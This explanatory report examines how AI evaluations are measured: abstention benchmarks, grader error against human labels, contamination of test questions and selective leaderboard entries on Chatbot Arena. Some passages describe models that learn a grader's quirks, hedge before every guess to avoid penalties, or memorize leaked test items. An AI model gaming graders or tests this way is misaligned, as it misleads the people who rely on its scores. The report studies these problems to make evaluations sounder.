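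A model that attached such a note to every reply could therefore do well on stale questions without distinguishing which answers had changed. This should lower its precision, because the same note on an answerable question would count as a needless abstention. But Kirichenko and colleagues also give the grader the benchmark's "should abstain" label. The prompt warns that the label can be noisy, but a grader that has it may still be more lenient about a disclaimer on an answerable question. That would make both recall and precision look better than they are. Anyone with the responses could test this by rerunning the grader with the labels hidden or reversed.

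For questions with reference answers, the same small model then grades correctness with a separate prompt. The researchers dropped any verdict other than "correct" or "incorrect" from the accuracy figures.

*AA-Omniscience* combines the two steps in a single four-way choice. Its grader is a September 2025 preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Artificial Analysis chose it because it agreed with manual grading more than three other models did, but the paper doesn't report the agreement rate. Under the benchmark's rules, a model that writes "I don't know, but it could be..." before every guess never loses a point. It gains no points for correct guesses either, so it can't outscore a model that always abstains, but users would still see its wrong guesses.

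Some of the prompt's examples also conflict. Numbers must be right to the last significant figure, yet 1.75 is an acceptable height for someone who is 1.73 meters tall. "100.2 million" is correct when the reference is 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the reference is 28. The label for a number that differs slightly from the reference may depend on which example the grader follows.

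Arora and colleagues avoided these judgments by training their model to put "I don't know" in a marked box, then searching for that exact text. The search costs almost nothing and always gives the same result for the same answer. But it misses every abstention worded differently, including a request for the dog's weight, so it works only with models that have learned to use the phrase. Telling an ordinary model to use a set phrase can also change the behavior being tested, as it did in Moon's experiments with small models.

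### How well graders agree with people

To check their grader, Kirichenko and colleagues had three of the researchers label 300 responses and discuss any disagreements. They used half of the responses to refine the grader and the other half to test it. On the test half, Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the human labels 88% of the time.

Pan and colleagues, who used AbstentionBench a year later, attribute a figure of 82.3% to the same researchers. The appendix to AbstentionBench supports 88%. It reports a precision of 86% and a recall of 83% for the grader, but not 82.3%, so the lower figure is probably a mistake.

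The appendix also compares two larger graders with almost the same overall accuracy. The published rates fit a test half with 60 abstentions and 90 answers, so readers can work out the errors behind them.

| Grader | Accuracy | Abstentions missed | Answers flagged as abstentions | Abstentions reported (true number 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 10 | 8 | 58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 15 | 3 | 48 |
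| GPT-4o | 89% | 14 | 2 | 48 |

GPT-4o made the fewest mistakes but would have understated the abstention rate by 8 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B's errors nearly cancel out in this sample, though they wouldn't in one with many more or many fewer abstentions.

All 300 responses in the check came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, so it didn't cover reasoning models, although AbstentionBench's best-known finding is that those models abstain less. None of the responses were to the mathematics and science problems.

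Three other studies compared graders with human annotators. *AgentAbstain* and *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) each used the majority view of three annotators. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) used one annotator and checked only responses to unanswerable questions.

| Study | Responses | Agreement | Abstentions missed | Answers flagged as abstentions |
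|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentAbstain* | 200 | 98% | 0 | 4 |
| *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* | 100 | 84% | 3 | 13 |
| *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* | 100 | 84% | 6 | 10 |

In all three, the grader more often marked an abstention where people saw none than missed a real one. Hedging was the main cause in the study of metacognition. Some responses argued at length that there was too little information and then gave a definite answer. The grader also mistook valid answers such as "No" and "Neither" for abstentions.

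The 98% agreement for *AgentAbstain* may be a little optimistic. *AgentAbstain* revised its grading rules during validation, for instance to count cases where an agent blocks a risky step but completes the safe ones. If the revisions were based on the same 200 responses, agreement on new responses would probably be lower. The three annotators were unanimous on only 91.5% of the responses.

In the study of over-searching, GPT-4o-mini graded its own responses. The researchers accept the grader's bias because, they say, it doesn't favor any particular model, but a check on one model's responses can't show that.

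Graders can also be too strict about correctness. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of questions about statutes, people accepted 72% of GPT-4o's answers but the grader accepted 62%, partly because it rejected accurate answers that left out detail. A model can lose points for being brief when the scoring rules have no category for partial answers.

### Five graders on the same 300 outputs

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared five graders with human labels on the same 300 outputs from small open models. The table totals their results across three stages of training. The last column shows how many more or fewer correct answers each grader would report than people did.

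| Grader | Agreement | Wrongly accepted as correct | Correct answers rejected | Errors and abstentions confused | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 91.0% | 1 | 25 | 1 | −24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.3% | 11 | 4 | 2 | +7 |
| GPT 5.5 | 92.7% | 8 | 14 | 0 | −6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 92.3% | 21 | 1 | 1 | +20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.3% | 8 | 6 | 0 | +2 |

gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 3.6 Flash have nearly the same agreement rate, but Gemini would report an accuracy almost 15 percentage points higher on identical outputs. Scores from different graders are clearly not comparable, even if both graders agree with people more than 90% of the time.

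The graders rarely confused errors with abstentions, but the task made that easy. They saw only a short final answer, without the reasoning, and only a third of the outputs came from models invited in their instructions to say "I don't know". The results therefore mainly measure how well the graders judge correctness.

A strict grader can still rank models fairly if it is equally strict with all of them. gpt-oss-20b, the grader Zhang and colleagues used for their main results, undercounted correct answers by 8 per 100 at every stage of training. GPT 5.5 overcounted them by 1 per 100 before the models were trained for accuracy and undercounted them by 5 per 100 afterwards. That 6-point shift would have hidden even the largest accuracy gain in the study, 5.9 points. Part of the shift could be chance, since each stage had only 100 outputs.

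### What grader error does to rankings

Suppose that a grader catches a share s of real abstentions and wrongly flags a share f of answers. If a model's true abstention rate is a, the grader will report:

reported rate = s × a + f × (1 − a)

With s = 90% and f = 14%, the results for two models are:

- true rate 50%: 0.90 × 0.50 + 0.14 × 0.50 = 52%
- true rate 20%: 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.14 × 0.80 = 29%

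The cautious model's rate is almost right, but the other model's is 9 points too high, and the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 23. Rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

a = (reported rate − f)/(s − f)

The same correction suggests that AbstentionBench may have understated its main finding. The grader counted Llama 3.3 70B as abstaining on 66% of unanswerable questions and its reasoning version, DeepSeek R1 Distill, on 46%. With the error rates from the validation set (s = 50/60 and f = 8/90), the true rates would be about 77% and 50%, a gap of 27 points instead of 20. For grader error to explain the whole gap, the grader would have to catch only about 57% of the reasoning model's abstentions, compared with 83% of the ordinary model's. That seems unlikely, but only human labels for the reasoning model's responses could rule it out.

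The correction assumes that s and f are the same for every model. Hedging is a matter of style, so f can differ a lot between models. In the next example, the grader catches 90% of both models' abstentions, but model A hedges before it answers and model B is terse. The last column applies the correction with f = 14% for both.

| Model | True abstention rate | Answers wrongly flagged | Reported rate | "Corrected" rate |
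|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (hedges) | 20% | 25% | 38% | 32% |
| B (terse) | 30% | 3% | 29% | 20% |

The grader ranks the two models in the wrong order, and the correction doesn't fix this. Measuring s and f separately for each model would, but it would require many more human labels. In the study of metacognition, the grader flagged 13 of 67 answers, or 19%, but with so few answers the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 30%. If that grader labeled 43% of new responses as abstentions, the corrected figure could be anywhere from 21% to 39%. Measuring a rate near 14% to within 3 percentage points takes about 500 human-labeled answers.

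Using two graders in one comparison causes a similar problem. Arora and colleagues graded their own model by exact match and the ordinary Qwen3-4B-Instruct with AbstentionBench's grader. Their model had an F1 of 0.68 at its most cautious setting, and Qwen had 0.59. If AbstentionBench's grader made errors at its usual rates, a model that made every decision correctly would get an F1 of only about 0.86 on their sample, whereas their own model, graded by exact match, could get 1. Part of the reason for Qwen's lower score may therefore be the grading.

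### Credit for a useful clarification

A yes/no label gives the same credit to "How much does your dog weigh?" and "Could you tell me more?", though only the first would help a dog owner get an answer. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a small model to identify what was missing from a question. In one of their examples, the user defines x by an equation and asks for x² + y without defining y, so a useful reply has to mention y.

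A model earned 0.3 points for writing "I don't know" in the required form on an unanswerable question, and another 0.7 if its clarification matched a reference. It lost a point for abstaining on an answerable question. The table shows how often some of the models abstained on unanswerable questions and how often they also gave a correct clarification.

| Model | Abstained | Abstained with a correct clarification |
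|---|---|---|
| Abstain-R1 | 68% | 55% |
| Abstain-R1 without the initial training on examples | 65% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B with five examples in the prompt | 46% | 37% |

The two versions of Abstain-R1 have almost the same abstention rate but different clarification rates, so a benchmark is more informative if it reports both. The clarification rate also depends on the instructions. Giving Qwen a few examples raised its clarification rate from 2% to 37% and left its abstention rate almost unchanged, so its low original clarification rate was probably due more to unfamiliarity with the expected reply than to an inability to find the missing fact.

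The reference clarifications are another weak point. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the training examples, and Liang and colleagues built the test with the same procedure. When the two DeepSeek models in the study abstained, they gave a clarification that the grader marked correct 86% and 89% of the time, the highest rates of any model without examples in its prompt. They may be good at clarifying, or their explanations may resemble the references. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that model graders can miss valid clarifications. Giving credit for clarifications is safest on questions with one deleted fact, because people can agree in advance on what the model should ask for.

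### What a shared protocol has to fix

A shared benchmark could avoid some arguments about hedging if its grader recorded separately whether a response contains a definite answer and whether it expresses doubt. The operator would still need a rule for scoring answers with disclaimers, but readers who disagreed with that rule could apply their own. If a user is likely to act on the answer, it makes sense to count it as an answer however the model qualifies it.

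The operator also has to keep the grader's exact version, prompt and settings unchanged. Kirichenko and colleagues found that removing randomness from the grader's output was crucial to its performance. Anyone can keep a copy of an open model such as Llama 3.1 8B, whereas a company can withdraw a hosted preview model. If the grader has to change, the operator should regrade the old responses so that every score in the ranking comes from the same grader.

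The human-labeled check set should include responses from the kinds of model that the benchmark ranks, including reasoning models, and people should label a new sample whenever a model with an unfamiliar style is added. These labels have to be separate from the ones used to tune the grader's prompt. For each model, the operator should publish how many abstentions the grader missed and how many answers it mistook for abstentions, because a single agreement rate doesn't show which error is more common.

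Developers may also train their models to suit a known grader. Pan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B both to assign training rewards and to grade the final results, so their model could have learned that grader's quirks. Zhang and colleagues used different graders for training and testing to reduce this risk, as did Liang and colleagues. Benchmark maintainers can regrade a sample of responses with a second, undisclosed grader and investigate any model whose score drops sharply.

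Finally, the operator should publish the responses and their labels, so that other researchers can find mistakes and try a better grader without paying to run the models again. If the question set is private, publishing the responses could reveal the questions, because responses often repeat them. The operator could then release only the labels and let outside auditors read the responses under an agreement not to share them.

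## How test questions leak into training and how to check for it

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. If a model was trained on a question, its response to that question is weak evidence of how it would respond to a new one.

### How questions reach a model

Developers collect much of their training text from the web, where questions from a published benchmark can appear in dataset files, papers and logs of other models' responses. Epoch AI, a research organization that tests models, publishes detailed logs of most of its runs but requires visitors to solve a CAPTCHA to read them, which keeps out the automated programs that gather training text.

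Developers can also train on a published question set deliberately, sometimes at the publisher's invitation. When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience*, it released 600 of the 6,000 questions to help labs develop factual and reliable models. Training on those 600 is legitimate, but it makes the model's score on them much less informative.

A filter that deletes only exact matches will miss near-copies such as translations, paraphrases and mathematics problems with new numbers. For factual questions, it is also hard to say where contamination begins. A model that learned a rule of contract law from a textbook has the knowledge that *AA-Omniscience* is meant to measure, but the case is less clear for a model trained on thousands of practice questions written from the same legal sources in the benchmark's format.

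A model with web access can also look up the answer during the test, even if the question never leaked into its training data. Artificial Analysis rules this out in *AA-Omniscience* by running it without tools. In FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test that the company also runs, an attempt scores zero if a scanner flags the model for looking up the solution. A search could spoil an abstention test even when the question has no answer, because the model may find a copy of the dataset that labels the question "unanswerable".

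### Why OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified

Some of the most detailed evidence about contamination comes from programming. Each task in SWE-bench asks a model to fix a bug or add a feature in open-source software, and the change counts as working if it passes the software's own tests. OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500, which it released on August 13, 2024 as SWE-bench Verified (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). The benchmark became a standard measure of progress in coding, but on February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced it had stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

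OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is faulty grading. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. Most of these had tests that required details the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name, or that checked for features nobody had asked for. Those tasks are about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that didn't happen to meet the hidden requirements would score at most about 84%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%.

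The second reason is contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 was given the correct fix and had 15 turns to find out what the other model had memorized. A separate model judged how much task-specific information each model revealed, and in the strongest cases another check confirmed that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID number.

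This method can show that a model has seen a task, but not how much the exposure raised its score. As a rough indication, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, or 6.2% of the benchmark. OpenAI treats these successes as signs of contamination but doesn't attribute each one to memory, and a capable model might sometimes guess a hidden requirement.

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* notes that OpenAI may have had a strategic interest in the announcement, because contamination can make competitors look better than they are. That is a reason for someone else to repeat the audit. However, OpenAI's evidence also counts against its own model, and the company published examples that others can try to reproduce.

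Older coding tests provide more direct evidence of an effect on scores. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a 2024 study of two of them, HumanEval and MBPP, in which models did better on the problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Problems that resemble a lot of existing code may also be easier, so memorization probably doesn't account for the whole gap.

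Retiring a benchmark only helps if there is a better one to replace it. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination, and then audited its 731 public tasks too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation after five months. The top score on the tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

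### How leaks distort abstention scores

Researchers have measured recall and its link to scores in coding. The effects on abstention described here are inferences from how the tests work.

Suppose the question about the 2010 engineering award appears with its answer in a model's training data. The model can now name the winner, so it should answer rather than abstain. But the question was in the test to represent thousands of equally obscure facts, and the model has learned only that one, so its score will overstate how well it can answer questions about the rest.

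The size of the distortion depends on the measure. For example, a model might get 400 of 1,000 questions right, get 300 wrong and abstain on 300. It then memorizes the answers to 50 of the questions it got wrong and 50 of those it abstained on.

| Measure | Before the leak | After the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 50% |
| Net score | 10 | 25 |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 50% |

The net score rises more than accuracy because replacing a wrong answer with a right one adds two points. The hallucination rate stays the same because the memorized questions drop out of both the numerator and the denominator. Anyone looking for leaks should therefore compare accuracy and the net score as well as the hallucination rate.

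An unanswerable question can leak along with its label. A model trained on "Which country will host the 2050 Olympics?" and the response "Nobody knows yet" may learn to give that response to that question but could still name a host for 2052. Its abstention score would improve without it getting any better at recognizing what it doesn't know. It might also keep saying "Nobody knows yet" after the organizers have chosen a host. Publishing the questions and hiding the labels would not prevent this, because readers can work out some labels themselves. For example, anyone can see that a question about a dog's prednisone dose is missing the dog's weight.

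Contamination can lower a model's score, rather than raise it, on problems with deleted context. AbstentionBench made its three datasets of this kind from tests that had been public for some time. A model that has memorized the original problem could fill in the missing facts and answer, which the benchmark would count as a failure to abstain.

OpenAI gives a similar example from SWE-bench Verified. The hidden tests for a task from Django, a tool for building websites, required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1, and it decided to implement it. The description alone would not explain where the model got this requirement.

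If an abstention benchmark removes the context from a problem that asks for a number, a model that still gives the exact original answer probably remembers it. This check works less well for multiple-choice questions, where a blind guess among four options matches the original answer a quarter of the time.

| What leaked | Likely effect on the model | Effect on its score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
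| An answerable question and its answer | Answers correctly | Rises | Measured in coding, inferred for factual questions |
| An unanswerable question and its label | Abstains on that question but not on new ones | Rises | Inferred |
| The original of a problem with deleted context | Fills in the missing facts and answers | Falls | Observed in a coding task, inferred for abstention |

These effects can offset each other, so a contaminated model could have a normal-looking total score. This is another reason to report scores for each kind of question separately.

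### Private questions and what a comparison can detect

The most direct protection is to keep questions private. Humanity's Last Exam published 2,500 questions and held back a private set to check whether models had been fitted too closely to the public ones. *AA-Omniscience* originally kept 90% of its questions private, on the grounds that developers could saturate the benchmark very quickly if they trained on most of it. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave private test sets more weight in its overall model ranking "to prevent gaming". By October, 60% of that ranking depended on tests with private questions or withheld answers, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

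Publishing only a tenth of the questions also limits how much a leak can raise a model's score. If a model with a net score of 40 memorized all 600 public questions in the original *AA-Omniscience*, its score on the full test would rise to 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 100 = 46. Six points is enough to change its place in a close ranking, but not to turn a poor model into a leading one.

A partly public benchmark also makes it possible to check for leaks, because a model that has memorized the public questions should do better on them than on private questions of the same difficulty. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis published this comparison for 86 models on *AA-Omniscience* v1.1. The correlation between the models' public and private net scores was 0.991, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. On average, the models scored 0.2 points lower on the public questions.

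These results are better read as a baseline for later comparison than as proof that nothing had leaked. The company had just replaced the 600 old public questions with a new public set, so developers had little or no time to train on it. It had also adjusted the new set so that accuracy, hallucination rate and overall performance would match between public and private questions, so the close agreement at launch is partly a result of the design. A gap that appeared later, in models trained after October 2026, would be more informative.

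The old public questions could now be a better test for leakage. They had been online for eleven months, so some newer models may have trained on them. Artificial Analysis could compare the newer models' scores on the 600 public questions with their scores on the 5,400 private ones to see whether the gap is larger than it was for models released before November 2025.

How large would one model's gap have to be before it meant anything? Each question contributes 1, 0 or −1 to the net score, so the standard deviation of a single result is at most 1, or 100 points on the published scale. It reaches that maximum when a model answers everything and gets half of it right. The standard error measures how far a score is likely to stray by chance because of which questions happen to be in a set. For the difference between two separate sets, it is at most:

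100 × √(1/n(public) + 1/n(private))

If nothing had leaked and the public questions were a random sample, the gap between public and private scores would exceed 1.96 standard errors about 5% of the time. The first version had 600 public and 5,400 private questions. Version 1.1 has 3,000 in total, and the table shows two possible ways to split them into public and private sets.

| Version | Public | Private | Largest standard error | Gap needed |
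|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 600 | 5,400 | 4.3 points | 8.4 points |
| v1.1, if a tenth is public | 300 | 2,700 | 6.1 points | 11.9 points |
| v1.1, if 600 are public | 600 | 2,400 | 4.6 points | 8.9 points |

A model with a gap of five points would therefore look normal under any of these splits. Suppose a model has a net score of 40 and memorizes a random share m of the public questions. Its public score rises by m × 60, so it would have to memorize 14% of the original public set, or about 84 questions, to produce a gap of 8.4 points. Even then, the observed gap would fall below the cutoff about half the time by chance.

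The standard errors in the table are upper limits. A model with 79% right and 12% wrong, like Claude Fable 5.2, has a standard deviation of about 68 points per question instead of 100. This lowers the cutoff for a split of 300 and 2,700 questions from 11.9 points to about 8. Choosing the public questions to match the private ones should also make gaps due to chance smaller than the formula gives.

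Testing many models makes false alarms more likely. With 86 models and a 5% error rate, about four would exceed the cutoff even if none had seen the questions. To keep the chance of any false alarm at about 5%, the tester would need a cutoff of roughly 3.4 standard errors, or about 15 points for the original benchmark and 21 for v1.1 with 300 public questions.

Adding private questions barely reduces the standard error, because most of the error comes from the smaller public set. With 600 public questions and an unlimited number of private ones, the standard error could still be as high as 4.1 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of three points in the worst case, a benchmark would need about 35,000 questions split evenly between the two sets. Results for individual fields are even less precise. If the original public set had 100 questions in each of the six fields, the cutoff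 within one field would be about 21 points.

The correlation is even less sensitive to a leak in a single model. Suppose the 86 scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, and one model gains 10 points on the public set by memorizing answers. The correlation would fall from 0.991 to about 0.990, and the average difference would change by about 0.1 points. Artificial Analysis plots all the models. The plot is more useful than either summary because a reader can look for a model far from the line.

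Some kinds of preparation wouldn't produce a gap between public and private scores. If a developer trained a model on thousands of similar questions written from the same kinds of documents, both scores would rise about equally. Comparing them can reveal whether a model memorized test items, but not whether its improvement would carry over to questions in a different style.

### Fresh questions

A question can't leak into training data collected before it was written. LiveCodeBench continually collects problems from programming competitions and records when each one appeared, so a tester can use only those published after a model's training data ends.

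Factual tests can be fresh in their wording or in the facts they ask about. Most questions in *AA-Omniscience* are new wordings of older facts, and test what a model has retained from ordinary sources. Fewer than 2% became answerable only in 2025. If a question is about an event after a model's training data ends, the model can't have learned the answer and should normally abstain if it has no web access. Testers can reliably label such questions "should abstain" without sampling the model hundreds of times.

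However, those labels last only until the next generation of models. A model could also score well by learning to abstain on any question with a recent date, while still inventing answers about obscure events in the 1970s. Some future events are easy to predict, and a correct prediction would be scored as a failure to abstain. Questions about recent events should therefore be only one category in an abstention test.

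Replacing questions also makes it harder to track progress over time. For v1.1, Artificial Analysis removed the old public set and questions that were too easy for models, added new questions and revised faulty ones. Models scored two points lower on average, with a median drop of 0.6 points, and the company warns against comparing the two versions directly. We can't tell from the average drop whether removing leaked questions caused any of it. An operator could separate the causes by keeping some private questions unchanged in both versions and reporting scores on those questions.

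Removing easy questions probably also removes some leaked ones, since many models will get a widely copied question right. It won't remove a question that leaked into only one developer's data, which is the kind of leak most likely to distort a ranking.

### Marker strings

A benchmark's publisher can put a canary string, a long, unique sequence of characters, in every file that contains test questions. Developers can then search their training data for the string and delete any document that includes it. If a model can reproduce the string, its training data almost certainly included one of those files or a copy.

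OpenAI recommends strictly filtering training data by canary strings and password-protecting published datasets. Passwords stop web crawlers, but not a person who downloads the file and posts it elsewhere. Canary strings work only if every developer filters for them and everyone who copies the questions includes the string. A blog post that quotes ten questions without the string would pass through the filter. A model that fails to reproduce the string may still have been trained on the questions, because it can learn a question without retaining the random characters beside it.

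Both measures are cheap, so there is little reason to leave them out. They mainly prevent accidental leaks.

### Rewritten twins

A tester can also rewrite each public question with different details but the same difficulty, then compare the model's answers to the two versions. In a school mathematics problem, for example, the tester could change the names and numbers. A model that solves the public version but fails the rewritten one may have memorized the answer.

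Comparing matched pairs takes fewer questions than comparing separate public and private sets. Suppose a model gets exactly one of the two versions right in 10% of 600 pairs. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then about 100 × √(0.10/600), or 1.3 percentage points, so a gap of 2.5 points would be detectable. With two unrelated sets of 600 questions, the gap might have to reach 5.7 points.

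A single failure on a twin is weak evidence, because models make unrelated mistakes too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, arranged in families of four related ones. The top five models solved 96% to 98% of individual questions but answered whole families correctly only 85.8% of the time on average. If a model gets each question right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will solve all four in a family 0.97⁴ = 88.5% of the time, so occasional errors could explain most of the drop. A tester should look for a consistent advantage on the published versions and check that people or clean models find the two versions equally hard.

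For abstention, rewriting works best on problems with deleted context. The tester changes the numbers in the original problem, deletes its context and asks only the final question. If a model gives the original problem's answer, it probably memorized it, because neither the prompt nor the rewritten problem leads to that number. The tester can also give the model the complete rewritten problem to check that it can solve it.

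Twin questions can't reveal leaks in tests of factual recall. Paraphrasing "Who won the engineering award in 2010?" leaves the answer unchanged, so a model that memorized it from the test will still give it under any wording. A question about the 2011 winner has a different answer, but that winner may be better or less well known. For simple facts, a tester has to compare large groups of questions or keep some of them private.

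### What private questions cost

When questions are private, outsiders can't check whether the answers are right. MMLU's questions are public, and EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that two researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models from three companies on 5,406 of them and found 63 wrong answers in the official key. The models' shared answer was correct in 61 of the cases the researchers resolved. OpenAI's audits of the two coding benchmarks also depended on access to the tasks, and its audit of SWE-Bench Pro covered only the public part.

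Wrong answer keys are particularly harmful when a test penalizes wrong answers. A model that gives the true answer loses a point when it should have gained one, so each faulty key can lower its score by two points. If 3% of the keys in a private test were wrong, the rate that OpenAI's researchers estimated for SimpleQA, a model that answered every question correctly would have a net score of 94. A model that knew less and abstained on the faulty questions would score 97.

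To test a closed model, the operator has to send the private questions to the developer's servers. One run of *AA-Omniscience* v1.1 sends 3,000 questions. The reference answers stay with the operator, but a developer that kept the questions could look up the answers. The questions would be easy to find in the developer's logs if the operator used the same instructions for each one, and *AA-Omniscience* published its instructions in 2025.

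The operator can ask developers to sign a contract not to store the questions or train on them, but it has few ways to verify that they comply. Running models on its own computers avoids the problem for open models, but not for the closed models that lead most rankings. The operator could also keep a reserve of questions that it has never sent to any developer, then compare how a developer's next model scores on the used and unused questions. This comparison would have the same limits on detecting small gaps as before.

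Readers also have to trust the operator to write fair questions, grade the answers properly and keep the questions from developers who might benefit, including any that pay for its services. On FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, Epoch AI lets outsiders read models' full responses to only 10 public questions. It ran the tests itself and is confident in the results, but outsiders can't confirm them from 10 examples. Ganhotra wants every published score, including those on companies' internal benchmarks, to come with the results of audits and leak checks.

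Publishing private questions after a delay would reduce several of these problems. An operator could retire part of the private set each year and release those questions with their labels, the models' responses and the dates when each developer's servers received the questions. Outsiders could then find wrong answer keys and recalculate past scores, though only after buyers had used the rankings. The operator would also have to replace the retired questions every year with new ones of similar difficulty. Having experts write them is expensive, and questions written by a single model, as in the original *AA-Omniscience*, may reflect that model's tendencies.

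## How repeated and selective entries distort public rankings

Keeping questions private stops developers from training on them, but a developer can still enter many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Every score is partly luck, because another set of equally hard questions would have given a slightly different one. A developer that enters enough versions will therefore probably get a score that overstates its model's ability.

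### How luck turns into rank

Suppose a developer enters ten equally good versions of a model. Each has a true net score of 40, which is the average it would get over many sets of similar questions. Each measured score has a standard error of 1 point, so nearly all ten fall between 38 and 42. The developer publishes the highest, which is about 41.5 on average, and withdraws the rest. A rival with a true score of 41 enters once. If the errors in the scores are independent, the developer's model ranks above the better rival about two times in three.

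For equally good versions with independent luck, the best score exceeds the true one by an average of:

- 0.6 standard errors with 2 entries
- 1.5 with 10
- 2.0 with 27
- 2.5 with 100

The gain grows slowly, so the first few extra entries matter most.

Versions of one model are not independent, though. They answer the same questions and tend to fail on the same ones, so an easy set of questions raises all their scores together. That shared luck doesn't help the developer choose between them. If the correlation between the versions' scores is ρ, only the remaining part of the luck affects which one wins, and the expected gain becomes:

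gain = (gain for independent entries) × √(1 − ρ)

*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) measured this correlation in five versions of a small Qwen model. It was 0.40 on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, and 0.94 on MMLU, the broad exam. The gain from 27 entries therefore falls from 2.0 standard errors to about 1.5 on GSM8K and 0.5 on MMLU.

### What researchers found on Chatbot Arena

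The most detailed evidence of selective entry comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operators turn the votes into scores, much as chess ratings are calculated from games. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed 2 million of these votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared less often than its competitors.

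Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names. Singh and colleagues collected a sample of votes from January to March 2025 and asked the code-named models who had made them. The researchers attributed 27 models to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 to Google, and none to academic labs. These counts are approximate because models can be wrong about their own origin. According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the developer with 27 versions then made one model public, and it ranked second.

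The researchers submitted entries of their own to see what a developer could gain from extra ones. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them.

The 17-point gap between the identical copies can only be luck. If the published margins of about ±21 points are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11, so a gap of that size is unremarkable. The 38-point gap is harder to attribute to luck. Two equally good models would differ by that much only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did prefer one version.

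Frequent appearances also give a developer more data, because each vote involves a prompt that the competing models' developers can often see. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, and that these two companies, Meta and Anthropic had together received 62.8%. They put the combined share of 83 models with downloadable weights at 29.7%, and that of 41 fully open-source models at 8.9%.

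The researchers tested whether such data would help by training three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for the same amount, with different shares of Arena data. They then compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, using GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
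| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the model's win rate, while its accuracy on MMLU fell slightly. The training made the model better at answering Arena-style prompts, with no sign of a broader improvement.

Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without announcing it, although its official list of retired models had only 47 entries. This affected 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones. Removals can also distort the scores of the remaining models, because Arena estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses against other models, and the prompts change over time. For example, a model removed before users started asking more programming questions is still scored on its results from the earlier mix of prompts.

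### The Arena's reply

LMArena, as the operators were then called, disputed most of these findings in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It put the share of open models at 40.9%, compared with 8.8% in the draft it was answering. Most of that difference comes from how "open" is defined, since the lower figure leaves out models such as Llama, whose weights are public but which aren't fully open source. Adding the two open categories in the published paper gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

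LMArena responded to the charge of preferential treatment by saying that any developer could submit as many versions as it had capacity to test, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. It also denied that the policy was unstated. The group behind the site, then known as LMSYS (2024), had published rules in March 2024 under which the leaderboard would list only publicly available models. But LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every developer could test multiple versions, which suggests that the existing rules hadn't made this clear.

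LMArena correctly pointed out that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error. Chance differences within those margins can still change a model's rank, and a reader who looked only at positions would have seen the same model listed twice, five ranks apart.

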